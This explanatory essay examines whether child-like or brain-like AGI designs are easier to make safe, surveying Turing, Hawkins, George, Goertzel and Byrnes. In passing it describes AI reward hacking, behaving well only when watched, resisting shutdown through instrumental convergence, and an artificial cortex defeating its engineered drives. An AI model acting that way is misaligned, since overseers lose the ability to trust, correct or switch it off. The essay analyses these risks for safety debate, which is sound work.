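# Whether child-like or brain-like designs make artificial general intelligence easier to make safe

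## The designs in question and what "easier to make safe" means

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine able to learn and do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Most companies trying to build it start from language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text. A smaller group of researchers and founders has tried other designs. Some want a machine that starts with almost no knowledge and learns by being taught, as a child does. Others want to find out how the brain learns and write software that works on the same principles. Several people in both camps have argued that the design itself would leave little risk of catastrophe, for instance because a baby is weak and teachable, or because a copy of the thinking part of the brain would have no urge to dominate anyone. Whether these reasons are good depends partly on facts about children, brains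 and software, and partly on which design and which safety claim is meant. Both sides of the argument often fail to separate the different designs and the different claims.

People disagree about what counts as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI with at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides that standard into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and the long-term storage of new memories. A Google vice president quoted in the journalist George Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, and adds that many people now use the word for superhuman intelligence. The exact definition matters little for safety, because the worry concerns any machine capable enough that people could not easily stop it or undo what it had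 done.

### Childhood, body and brain

A developmental design starts with little knowledge and learns gradually from experience and teaching. An embodied design learns by sensing and acting through a body, real or simulated. A brain-like design uses learning and reasoning principles taken from the brain, without copying any individual's brain. Human infants have all three traits, which is probably why people often discuss them together, but a machine can have any one without the others.

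In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed a "child machine" that he expected to have no legs and possibly no eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education needs only some form of two-way communication. The machine also didn't have to resemble a brain inside, since one version he considered had a complete system of logic built in.

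Many current robots have a body but do not learn the way a child does. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading approach, in which engineers train a large neural network on internet-scale data and only then adapt it to control a robot. Neural networks were named after and first inspired by nerve cells, so "brain-like" is a matter of degree. But Leadholm and colleagues argue that the standard training method, which sends error corrections backwards through the whole network, conflicts with several facts of neurobiology.

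Recursive Cortical Networks, a visual recognition model from the company Vicarious, are an example of a brain-like system with neither a body nor a childhood. The model's design borrowed from the visual cortex, and Vicarious used it to read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites show to keep out automated visitors. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), a review of research on machines that build up their own picture of the world, reports that the model was trained on clean examples of letters in representative fonts, while rival programs needed large sets of distorted letters.

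Designs often combine these approaches too. Monty, the software of the Thousand Brains Project in California, is both brain-like and embodied. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes Monty's repeating unit, which is modelled on the cortical column, a small block of tissue that recurs throughout the neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Each unit receives input from one small patch of the world and learns an object by moving across it, as a person might learn a coffee cup by running one fingertip over it. Monty builds its models of objects from its own exploration, so it starts blank, as developmental designs do, but it has had nothing like an upbringing.

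These designs differ from whole brain emulation, which would mean scanning a particular person's brain in fine detail and running the copy on a computer. A successful emulation would presumably have that person's memories, attachments and temper, so people who trusted the original would have some reason to trust the copy. They lack that reason to trust a brain-like design, because it doesn't copy a particular person. Clay and colleagues do not try to simulate the electrical spikes of nerve cells, and they are willing to depart from neuroscience wherever an engineering solution works better.

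A language model is a neural network that engineers train first to predict text, most of it written by people, and then train further to be useful. As Musser explains, predicting the next word well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world, so the finished model has absorbed a large share of what adults have written before people start using it. But language models have usually lacked continual learning, which keeps changing a system after people start using it. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and its 2025 successor, GPT-5, no points for the ability to store new long-term memories. A child-like or brain-like machine would instead start with little knowledge and keep learning indefinitely.

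### Turing's child machine and its descendants

Turing proposed starting with a child's mind to reduce the programming work. He guessed that a machine able to pass for a person in a typed conversation would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He estimated that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He hoped a child's mind would be far easier to program because it resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and that education would supply the rest.

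Turing expected that finding a good child machine would take more than one attempt. The experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He thought it would be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can also think of a remedy.

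The teaching would rely partly on rewards and punishments. A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat whatever had led up to it, and a punishment would make it less likely. Turing saw that a pupil taught only this way could receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so he also wanted "unemotional" channels, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders. He had tried some of this on one simple child machine and taught it a few things, but he called his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

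Turing did not claim that such a machine would be safe, and one of his remarks gives reason to doubt it. He wrote that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict the pupil's behaviour. Bieger, Thórisson and Wang later took up his suggestion in *Safe Baby AGI* (2015) and argued that a good upbringing is the best hope of getting a safe AGI.

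In between, a number of groups had tried to build something of the kind. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1990s, Rodney Brooks's Cog project made a humanoid robot on the hypothesis that human-level intelligence requires the sort of contact with people that infants get; work on it had stopped by 2003. The organisations whose founders matter most here are these:

- Numenta, which Jeff Hawkins founded in 2005 with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George, set out to turn a theory of the neocortex into software.
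- The Thousand Brains Project grew out of that research, and in January 2025 Numenta made it an independent nonprofit under Viviane Clay.
- Vicarious, which George and Scott Phoenix started in 2010, applied ideas from the brain to vision and robotics. Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Alphabet, took over the business in 2022, while George and a smaller team went to DeepMind. George gives his goals as understanding how the brain works and building AGI.
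- Novamente was Ben Goertzel's company of the 2000s, which planned to teach its system through a body in a virtual world.
- OpenCog, which Goertzel and others launched in 2008, is an open-source project that carried on from Novamente's design. It mixes logic with several kinds of learning and is only loosely brain-like.
- SingularityNET, which Goertzel co-founded in 2017, runs a network for sharing AI services and supports further work on OpenCog.
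- GoodAI, which the video-game entrepreneur Marek Rosa founded in Prague in 2014, planned to send its AI through a "school" of graded tasks.

### Where a machine's goals come from

Turing's rewards and punishments are close to what is now called reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to favour those that score well. The reward function is the scoring rule, so it shapes what the system learns to pursue. Writing a good one is harder than it looks. If a cleaning robot earns a point for every load of dirt it picks up, the best policy may be to tip the dirt out and collect it again, even though the designers wanted a clean floor.

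Animals have a rough equivalent in innate drives, which make some events, such as eating, pain and company, pleasant or unpleasant before any learning. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AGI, locates these drives mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, separate from the cortex, which does most of the learning. A system can also learn a great deal without reward. Monty builds its models of objects that way, and Leadholm and colleagues leave adding reinforcement learning to future work. A model of the world doesn't by itself give a system a motive to act, and much of the dispute about brain-like designs is about what happens when someone adds one.

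Alignment means getting a system to have the aims its designers intend. It differs from both competence and good behaviour under supervision. A pupil who has learned only to avoid punishment may behave perfectly in front of the teacher and differently once the teacher leaves. From outside, it is hard to tell that pupil from one who wants to behave well.

Two general ideas explain why many researchers expect alignment to be difficult. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent machine could in principle pursue almost any goal, including a pointless or horrible one. If this is right, nobody can count on greater intelligence to make a machine kind. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to survive, gain resources and resist being changed. For example, a machine with the goal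 of proving theorems and one with the goal of selling shoes can both achieve more if nobody switches them off. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard credits this idea to Steve Omohundro, who published it in 2008, and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Both ideas describe what is possible for agents in general, or likely for agents that pursue goals competently, but they do not determine what goals a particular design would have. An advocate of brain-like machines can therefore accept them and still argue that a given design would have no goals of its own, or that a good upbringing would give it decent ones. Bieger and colleagues object to instrumental convergence itself. They write that an all-knowing machine might see at once that people stood in its way, but a real one, with many goals and limited time and knowledge, might never think of it, or might regard people as partners.

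### How strong is the claim?

In this debate, a machine is "safe" if it will not cause a catastrophe through its own actions. Deliberate misuse by people is a separate danger, which Bieger and colleagues explicitly exclude. Even under this definition, the claim that child-like or brain-like machines are safe can mean at least three things.

The strongest version of the claim is that the design is safe by nature, meaning that the machine will be harmless whatever its builder does. One realistic way of building it that ends in disaster is enough to refute this.

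A more modest claim is that the design is safe if its builders take care. Bieger and colleagues hold this view. They think nobody can give a mathematical guarantee for a system that learns in an unpredictable world, and they compare AGI with nuclear energy and genetic engineering. The claim is useful only to the extent that somebody knows what taking care involves. Even if true, it implies a low overall risk only if everyone who builds such a machine takes care, including imitators and competitors in a hurry. A founder who thinks the danger to the world is small must either assume that they all will or rely on the bolder claim.

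The comparative version is that the design is easier to make safe than the alternatives, so the same skill and effort would lead to a lower chance of catastrophe. A design could meet this standard and still be very dangerous, or fail it even though careful people could manage it perfectly well, because an alternative was easier still. The answer therefore depends on the alternative, which has changed over time. When Hawkins started Numenta, the obvious comparison was with a hypothetical program whose goals a programmer had written by hand. Today it is with language models, which people use every day and whose faults they can study.

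Arguments in this area tend to switch between meanings of "easier to make safe". For example, someone shows that a baby machine would be weak at first, which is relevant to whether careful builders could manage it, and then concludes that the machine is harmless.

### What supports it

Supporters offer four main reasons for thinking such machines safe, or safer:

- They would have no drives. A copy of the neocortex would lack the older parts of the brain that make animals hungry, frightened or ambitious, and so would have no motive to seize power.
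- There would be time to correct them. A machine that starts as a baby knows little and can do little, so its teachers can find faults and fix them before it becomes powerful.
- They would have human-like values. A machine that grows up among people would learn what people care about, as children do. Some versions of this argument add a body, or built-in social instincts such as sympathy and guilt.
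- Their workings would be visible. People could look inside and see what the machine knows and intends. Clay and colleagues deliberately kept many parts of Monty simple so that researchers could inspect and debug them, though they add that more powerful and "more inscrutable" parts may replace these later.

These reasons apply to different designs, so a builder does not get all of them just by choosing one design. Builders have time to correct a machine that starts slowly, but a brain-like machine would lose its slow start if its owners could load it with the knowledge of an earlier copy. Whether people can see how a machine works depends on particular engineering choices, and Turing expected a child machine to be opaque. The absence of drives is hard to reconcile with human-like values, because children seem to bring many drives of their own to their moral education.

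The arguments also support claims of different strength. If the argument about drives were sound, it would come close to showing that a bare copy of the neocortex is safe by nature. The argument about time to correct can only support a weaker claim, because time helps only if people use it and know what to look for.

No one can yet test any of this directly. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are language models. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examines one of them, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires a program to work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar environments for itself, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI had arrived, and the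 AGI Society replied that there is no generally accepted test for it.

No developmental or brain-like design is close to this. Monty can recognise household objects and judge their orientation, and Leadholm and colleagues call it "nascent". The Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04* (2026), a review of the first quarter of the year, lists a working prototype in a physics simulator, some work with ultrasound, and better modelling of objects made of parts. A system at that level could not cause a catastrophe whatever its design, so its good record is no evidence that a more capable successor would be safe. The evidence has to come instead from children, neuroscience, small learning systems in laboratories, and language models, though language models lack the features that are supposed to make these designs safe.

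## What the founders believed and whether it explains their low estimates of risk

Jeff Hawkins, Dileep George and Ben Goertzel formed their views on the risk long before there was much evidence. All three have spent decades on designs other than scaled language models, and all three have argued in public against people who expect AGI to destroy humanity. Their designs may explain their confidence, but a founder can believe that his own machine would be harmless and still be unworried about AGI for a different reason.

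Several other reasons come up often. AGI may be too far away to worry about. People may be able to correct mistakes as they appear. Human misuse may be a larger danger than anything a machine does by itself. Or a world without AGI may be so dangerous that building it seems safer. Someone who is calm because AGI is remote should become less calm as it gets closer, while someone who trusts a particular design shouldn't care much about the date but should be nervous about machines built in other ways.

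### Jeff Hawkins

In December 2014 Hawkins told a Silicon Valley audience that copying the neocortex was the fastest way to build intelligent machines. "We're going to finish this off in less than five years, I believe," he said. According to a summary of the event in the trade publication EE Times, which the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson reproduces in *Reverse engineering the neural cortex*, Hawkins also assured the audience that artificial intelligence wasn't inherently dangerous, but said that the ability to self-replicate was.

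He explained what he meant by this in a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Jeff Hawkins*). A self-replicating thing copies itself without help, as a virus does. Hawkins pointed out that an engineered virus could wipe out humanity with no intelligence at all, and he said that people should never create a self-replicating machine. He didn't think anyone was close to creating one, and he thought a factory that could build new factories, and find the materials and energy for them, was at least a hundred years away. This is reassuring about robots but less so about software, which can copy itself onto any computer that will run it. Hawkins mentioned the "virtual world" only in passing.

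In 2021 Hawkins published *A Thousand Brains*, which gives his full argument that a copy of the neocortex would have no more goals of its own than a map does. That July the podcast host Sam Harris (2021) questioned him about AI risk and the alignment problem in *The Future of Intelligence*. *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a sceptical blog post on their conversation, quotes Hawkins as saying that people who fear existential threats "don't understand what intelligence is", but also that "I do worry about it a lot" and that he didn't want to do something stupid.

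These remarks are more consistent than they look. Hawkins told Fridman that AI was a dangerous technology, perhaps particularly so, and that he was "totally worried" about people applying it badly. He disagreed with people who feared AI only about whether an AI system would ever turn on humanity by itself. He was sure it would not, and said that the intelligence side was "not risky at all".

Harris had used the word "intuition", and Hawkins told Fridman that this was the problem with Harris's position. Hawkins said his own confidence came from knowledge of the machine he meant to build, "something I understand completely or at least well enough". Fridman objected that engineers had understood how early recommendation systems worked but hadn't foreseen what those systems would do to society once millions of people used them. In reply, Hawkins compared his machine to a computer, whose designer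 can't predict what people will use it for but does know that it will never add a register, one of its small internal stores, to its own circuits. This reply works for the parts of a machine that learning doesn't change, but it doesn't obviously work for the goals the machine develops, which are the subject of the dispute.

Hawkins gives the design as his reason for seeing little risk, and the timing of his predictions supports this. A distant date can't explain his calm in 2014, when he expected the cortex to be understood before the end of 2019. Around 2020 he guessed that this might take up to another twenty years. His estimate had grown several times longer, but his opinion of the risk had hardly changed, which is what one would expect if the date had never mattered much to him. The missed deadline does weaken his case, though, because the case depends on how well he understands the mechanism,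 and he had already been wrong about how soon he would understand it.

However, the design argument doesn't support everything Hawkins uses it to support. He told Fridman that, besides a cortex, a working machine would need some kind of body, physical or virtual, some goals, and built-in safeguards like the system in his car that brakes before a collision. Its builders would have to choose those goals and safeguards, so even on his own account the machine would be safe only if they chose well.

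Hawkins is also reassuring about machines he thinks are badly designed. In *‘AI will not destroy humanity’*, an interview conducted after the release of ChatGPT, the Chinese journalist Sima asked him whether AI threatened humanity's survival. Hawkins said that he saw no direct existential risk, referred readers to his book for the reasons, and named misinformation and warfare as the obvious dangers. Chatbots contain no copy of the cortex, and earlier in the interview he had said that they know only the statistics of text and will always be limited because they can't move about and interact with the world. His calm about language models therefore seems to come at least partly from thinking they will never be very capable. That belief is separate from his belief about drives, and by late 2026 it had become much harder to hold.

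A difference in values may also play a part. The Trajectory's podcast interview *Jeff Hawkins* is subtitled "Building a Knowledge-Preserving AGI to Live Beyond Us". Hawkins had told Fridman that he wanted humanity to survive, but wouldn't think it terrible if its final product were intelligent machines, quite unlike people, that carried human knowledge into space. A person who thinks of such machines as offspring may find the thought of losing control to them less alarming than most people do. This wouldn't by itself make losing control seem less likely to them, but it could easily affect how much time they spend worrying about it.

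### Dileep George

George helped to start Numenta, but in his published statements he gives different reasons from Hawkins's for considering the risk low. In March 2015, Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* quoted him as saying that AI researchers were "a long way away" from building anything that should concern the public.

George set out his position more fully the following January in *Artificial Intelligence Is Going to Make the World 'Thrive'* (2016), which begins with a robot that is asked to dry up some spilled water and goes on to dry up the oceans. George thought this was a Hollywood scenario. He argued that human-level AI would take teams of scientists many years and would still need fundamental discoveries. It would arrive in steps, and companies would show off each one, because a robot that could treat Ebola patients or clean up the Fukushima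 nuclear plant would be newsworthy and valuable. Researchers would also have to solve common sense before they came close to AGI, and a robot clever enough to find a way to dry up the oceans would almost certainly be clever enough to understand why it shouldn't.

Only the point about common sense concerns the nature of the machine, and it would apply to any intelligent system, not just a brain-like one. It also conflates understanding an objection with caring about it. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a robot might understand why people want to keep the oceans and carry on anyway.

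George acknowledged some risks. He wrote that AI carried both risks and rewards, agreed with economists who wanted government help for workers displaced by automation, and mentioned that Vicarious had contributed to an open letter and a research agenda on the way to human-level AGI.

In May 2024 George gave an interview, The Trajectory's *Dileep George* (2024), subtitled "Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor". That advice would have little point if AI were bound to remain a tool. He said several times that people would notice problems as AI developed and adapt to them. This builds on his article, since gradual and public progress would give people the chance to adapt. Steven Byrnes, who knows George's work well and agrees with much of it, couldn't recall him ever discussing what an AGI would be motivated to do.

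There is only a weak case that George's beliefs about design led to his low estimate of risk. He trusts slow progress and human correction, and he could have done so while working on any kind of AI. His choice of design may still have mattered indirectly. If he thought AGI needed principles from the brain that nobody had yet found, he had a reason to expect a long wait, though he could have inferred little from that belief about how AGI would behave.

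### Ben Goertzel

Goertzel has been arguing about this for longer than either of them. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sponsored some of his early work on AGI. Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, became convinced that AGI would probably kill everyone, and in 2010 Goertzel published the essay "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". In 2025 he wrote in a post that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, got AGI all wrong.

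Goertzel explained himself at length in 2026 to the podcast host Liron Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. Shapira asked for his "P(doom)", the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Goertzel said the question wasn't very useful, because nobody had a rational way to estimate the answer, but that if he had to pick a number he would say π percent. "Pi is a very nice number," he added. He was joking about the question, so his answer shouldn't be treated as a forecast. Even taken literally, it would mean a chance of about one in thirty-two, which few people would call low for the end of humanity. Hawkins and George gave no number in the interviews and articles described here.

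The rest of the conversation makes it hard to call Goertzel's estimate low. Shapira suggested a figure of less than 0.01 percent, which Shapira associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Goertzel said the figure might be reasonable but seemed optimistic about geopolitics, because he thought the danger from weapons and warlike governments was higher than that even without AGI. He agreed that a superintelligence could kill everyone, and he thought software well short of human intelligence could too if someone connected it to the world's most powerful weapons.

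He doesn't think the danger is far off, either. Around 2007 he was giving talks on how to reach human-level AGI within ten years "if we really, really try". He now expects it around 2029, with significantly superhuman systems six to twelve months later. He considers the period just after the first human-level AGI the most dangerous. He fears that rival governments will each control an early AGI and push it to improve itself faster than the others, in a military race to superintelligence.

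Goertzel is hopeful partly because of the design he has in mind. A later post, which Shapira read out to him, accuses Yudkowsky of treating intelligence as pure optimisation and ignoring the bodily and social experience that shapes real minds. Goertzel wants an architecture with compassion among its top-level goals, and he thinks people should then raise the system much as they would a child. He told Shapira that this was probably no harder than other major engineering achievements, such as a laptop or a bridge. He had been more guarded in 2025 on the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)*, where he said he didn't expect anyone to be able to guarantee an AGI's values, only to get them approximately right.

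All of this depends on somebody building the machine in the right way, and Goertzel says the leading companies aren't doing so. When Shapira asked how he would feel about a laboratory that pushed AI past human level without giving it any particular values, Goertzel replied that this wouldn't make him very happy. He had worked on a mathematical argument that a superintelligence which started out compassionate would probably stay so, and was satisfied with it. He had also tried to convince himself that one which started out nasty would become kind, but hadn't managed it. His beliefs about design therefore support the modest claim that some AGIs would be safe if careful people made them, but give him no reason to be relaxed about the AGIs that other people are making.

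Yet when Shapira asked Goertzel what he would do with a dial that could halve the time to everyone's next breakthrough, Goertzel said he would speed things up, partly because he expected to reach AGI before his competitors anyway. He had given a more general reason in a 2010 post, where he wrote that people who avoided creating beneficial AGI because of speculative concerns were "killing my grandma", since AGI could cure diseases and extend life. He also told Shapira he had become somewhat convinced that a beneficial superintelligence might be the only way to stop humanity from destroying itself.

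That last belief is a reason to accept the risk of AGI, but not to think the risk is small. Goertzel is better described as thinking that the alternative is bad and that his own group could do the job properly.

### People who shared the beliefs and people who didn't

If beliefs about brain-like design made people calm about risk, other people with the same beliefs should be calm too. Byrnes is the most useful case because he agrees with Hawkins about so much. Hawkins's work first got him interested in the idea that neuroscience might lead to AGI. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning procedure that researchers could work out, and like Hawkins he places the drives outside the cortex. He still believes that a machine built on these principles could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, unless somebody first finds out how to give it good motives.

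Hawkins and Byrnes differ over how hard it is to add goals and safeguards to a finished cortex. Hawkins sees this as ordinary engineering, like fitting automatic brakes to a car, while Byrnes sees it as the main unsolved technical problem. So the belief that a cortex has no goals of its own is reassuring only to someone who also believes that supplying the goals will be fairly easy. Goertzel's remark about laptops and bridges suggests that he holds the second belief without the first, since he wants motivation at the centre of his system from the start. Confidence in engineering may explain more of the founders' optimism than any view about the cortex or childhood.

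DeepMind is a looser comparison because its founders never proposed, as Hawkins did, to copy the cortex and leave out the drives. Demis Hassabis took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience and Shane Legg worked in a computational neuroscience unit before they founded the company with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, and its research drew openly on ideas from the brain. In 2023 Hassabis and Legg signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their example doesn't test Hawkins's argument directly, but it shows that people can build a company partly on an interest in brains and still worry seriously about AI.

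People could also be relaxed about the risk without any special belief about design. LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI research, told Popular Science in 2015 that human-level AI was a difficult and perhaps hopeless goal, which made superintelligence irrelevant for the foreseeable future. George made a similar comment in the same article, and a reader could not tell from it which of the two men was basing his work on the brain. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2014), who was running his own AI company, Geometric Intelligence, also expected a long wait. But in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t a Threat–Yet*, he thought that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had a point about the existential threat, though it was many decades off. In the mid-2010s, expecting a long wait was enough to keep even someone who thought the danger was real from treating it as urgent.

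### Interests and hindsight

All three founders had something to lose if the public or investors became afraid of AI. Yoshua Bengio, then head of a machine learning laboratory in Montreal, told Popular Science that his colleagues were worried about fear-mongering, and the article listed the loss of investors and students as a possible effect. George wrote his 2016 article as co-founder of a start-up, while taking part in the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos. Hawkins told Sima that Numenta had developed technology to make language models much cheaper to run. Goertzel had the most visible interest, because his network and its partners issue a digital token, which Shapira reported had a total market value of $541 million. Developers who write code for the platform are paid from a reserve of these tokens. Goertzel was also preparing to raise money for a new AGI company.

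Interests like these are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but they don't explain well who ended up on which side. Hassabis and Legg had at least as much money at stake, yet they signed the 2023 statement. Bengio also signed it, eight years after complaining about fear-mongering. Goertzel volunteered that he had tried and failed to prove the most comforting version of his own view, which someone only protecting his investment probably wouldn't admit.

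Self-justification is harder to rule out, because both Hawkins and Goertzel describe motives for their work that had nothing to do with safety. Hawkins told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he got into the field out of curiosity about who he was and what goes on in his head when he thinks. Goertzel told Shapira that he began out of curiosity and enjoyment of tinkering, and that the idea of AGI as humanity's rescue became more prominent as he got older. By their own accounts, neither man established that AGI would be safe before deciding to build it, and the safety arguments may have made it easier to carry on. When Shapira asked Goertzel for the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, he said he had never tried to calculate it, and that doing so "wouldn't change my actions in life in any way".

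Interviews can't show how much of this is reasoning and how much is habit, because people are giving their reasons when asked, often years after the choice. Nobody asked Hawkins whether he would have abandoned cortex-based designs if he had come to think them dangerous, and his answer wouldn't have proved much. Founders are also a self-selected group. A neuroscience enthusiast who decides that brain-like AGI could be catastrophic is less likely to start a company to build it, and may work on safety instead, as Byrnes did. Even if beliefs about design had no effect on anyone's opinion of the risk, the people who founded such companies would still tend to be less worried about it.

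## Would a copy of the neocortex have no dangerous goals?

Hawkins's confidence rests mainly on a claim about the brain, that the part which makes people intelligent is separate from the part which makes them want things. His case, in *A Thousand Brains*, and in interviews, comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The neocortex learns a model of the world.
2. A model, like a map, wants nothing.
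3. Fear, hunger, ambition and the desire to live come from the "old brain", Hawkins's name for everything outside the neocortex.
4. Engineers will copy the neocortex and leave the old brain out.
5. So the machine will not resist people or compete with them.

The argument's claims about the brain are roughly right, and even Byrnes, who has criticised the argument at the greatest length, accepts a version of them. The weak premise is the prediction about what engineers will build, which doesn't fit Hawkins's own plans.

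### What a model can do without wanting anything

Hawkins has several reasons for thinking that the neocortex is a general-purpose learner. Its circuits look much the same in the regions that handle vision, touch and language. The visual region takes on other work in blind people. The human neocortex also grew large within a few million years, which is probably too short a time for many separate abilities to evolve, but long enough for one circuit to be copied many more times. And people can learn to program computers, though they didn't evolve to do so. Not all neuroscientists are convinced. The neocortex also does nothing useful without other structures, such as the thalamus and the hippocampus, so a working copy would have to include some of those too.

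A model of this kind can represent danger without fearing it. Hawkins said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a machine could understand the world deeply and not care whether anyone switched it off. He said the desire to live comes from evolution, and noted that the hummingbird in his backyard cares about its offspring without being clever. When Fridman suggested that a machine might come to value its own survival because a sense of mortality is useful for getting things done, Hawkins replied that people don't learn to want to live.

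Instrumental convergence gives Fridman's suggestion a firmer basis, since staying switched on helps with almost any task. But this argument applies only to a machine that already has a task. A bare model has none, so Hawkins seems to be right about it.

The comparison with a map fails because surveyors decide what goes on a map, whereas a machine that learns by exploring needs something to direct its attention. In *Two subsystems*, part of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes (2026) imagines a learner without any such direction. It might spend eternity finding deeper and deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people and technology completely. Human babies don't do this, and he thinks one reason is that the brainstem forces their attention onto faces and speech sounds. If he is right, even a machine that only builds models needs some guidance from outside the cortex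 while it learns.

### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, based on which parts learn their contents. The learning subsystem takes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala and the cerebellum. He argues that it starts out with essentially random contents and becomes useful to the animal only through experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Its circuits do specific jobs that the genes set in advance, and one of the most important is to send rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem.

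This explains how similar learning machinery can produce very different animals. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts in the autumn, while a human's rewards gaining social status. It also explains why animals seem to process sights and smells twice. A mouse runs away when a dark shape expands above it, because the shape may be a bird. The genes can't connect this reaction to the cells in the visual cortex that recognise birds, because learning determines which cells those will be. So the steering subsystem has a cruder visual system of its own, already connected to the circuit for running away.

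Hawkins describes much the same arrangement in his book, with the neocortex proposing plans and the old brain judging them. He imagines a conversation in which the old brain says it is hungry. The neocortex answers, without any feeling, that it knows of two places with food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The old brain reacts with alarm to the mention of tigers, and the neocortex drops the plan to cross the field.

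The judge doesn't need to understand much. Suppose engineers want robots to build a colony on Mars, which is one of Hawkins's own hopes for intelligent machines. A robot might need an oxygen plant, which needs a gear, which needs a lubricant. The judge has no concept of a lubricant, but it can learn to approve of whatever the cortex associates with things it already approves of, so approval spreads backwards from the colony to the lubricant. Byrnes thinks human brains do something like this. A goal like "find a lubricant" therefore combines a drive from the steering subsystem with the idea of a lubricant from the learning subsystem.

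Other researchers have found the division useful. Asterisk's essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls it a "remarkable synthesis". The essay's author had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain. The division is still a theory, and the boundary is not always sharp, since the brainstem calculates reward partly from signals sent by the cortex.

The division resembles the popular story of a "lizard brain" with a mammalian brain stacked on top, which biologists now reject. Half a billion years ago, the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of all the supposed layers, including the tissue that became the neocortex in mammals. Hawkins's terms "old brain" and "new brain" come from that story. But his argument works without it, because it depends on whether a part of the brain learns its contents or has them built in, and both kinds of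 part can be equally old. Byrnes keeps the two-part picture without the evolutionary history.

### Where the higher aspirations come from

Hawkins tends to write as though the old brain supplied only motives that people would be better off without. In a late chapter of *A Thousand Brains*, he describes "we" as the intelligent model in the neocortex, trapped in a body largely controlled by the old brain, an "ignorant brute". In his account, "we" can imagine a better future, but the old brain could ruin it. The book also has a section on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain.

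Byrnes points out that this contradicts an earlier chapter, in which Hawkins writes that the neocortex's model of the world has no goals or values by itself. If that is true, the neocortex can't want a better future or work against the brainstem, so something else must make that future attractive. Byrnes argues that this is the steering subsystem, which produces the desire to understand the universe just as it produces hunger.

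Hawkins could easily resolve the contradiction by saying that our better aspirations also start in the old brain and that the neocortex works out what they require. His argument would keep the same form but be less reassuring, because a machine without an old brain would then lack curiosity and compassion as well as greed. Any concern it had for people would have to come from whatever its engineers put in the old brain's place.

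Byrnes also points out that Hawkins, who has a neocortex and built-in drives, dislikes some of those drives and makes plans to defeat them. If that can happen in a human brain, an artificial cortex might also come to work against the motivation system that engineers gave it. Hawkins sees this as a triumph of intelligence in humans, but doesn't seem to consider that it could be a risk in machines.

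### A cortex alone was never the plan

Byrnes's central objection is that it hardly matters whether a cortex is safe by itself, because "A cortex by itself was never the plan!" Hawkins himself remarks in his book that nobody would want to send a team of construction robots to Mars only to find them lying around in the sunlight. When Hawkins explained the idea to Fridman, he allowed that a neocortex might not be useful without some desire or motivation. So the machine people use will have a steering subsystem of some kind, and the machine's safety will depend on what is in that subsystem.

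Byrnes sorts the possible drives into three kinds. The first kind may be necessary for intelligence. His main example is curiosity, and he also includes a tendency to attend to useful things such as human language. A machine that starts with no knowledge can't yet predict that exploring will be useful, so exploring has to be rewarding in itself. He thinks engineers might be able to remove the curiosity drive later, because a machine that knows the world will look for information when it needs it for a goal, such as inventing a better solar cell.

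One reader asked Byrnes whether curiosity might arise from the way the cortex is organised, without a brainstem. This matters for Hawkins's argument, because a bare copy of the cortex would then have at least one drive. Byrnes answered that the cortex needs no motive to correct its model when a prediction fails, but that choosing to investigate something surprising is a decision, and he thinks decisions depend on reward. He admitted that assigning a particular circuit to one subsystem or the other can be somewhat arbitrary.

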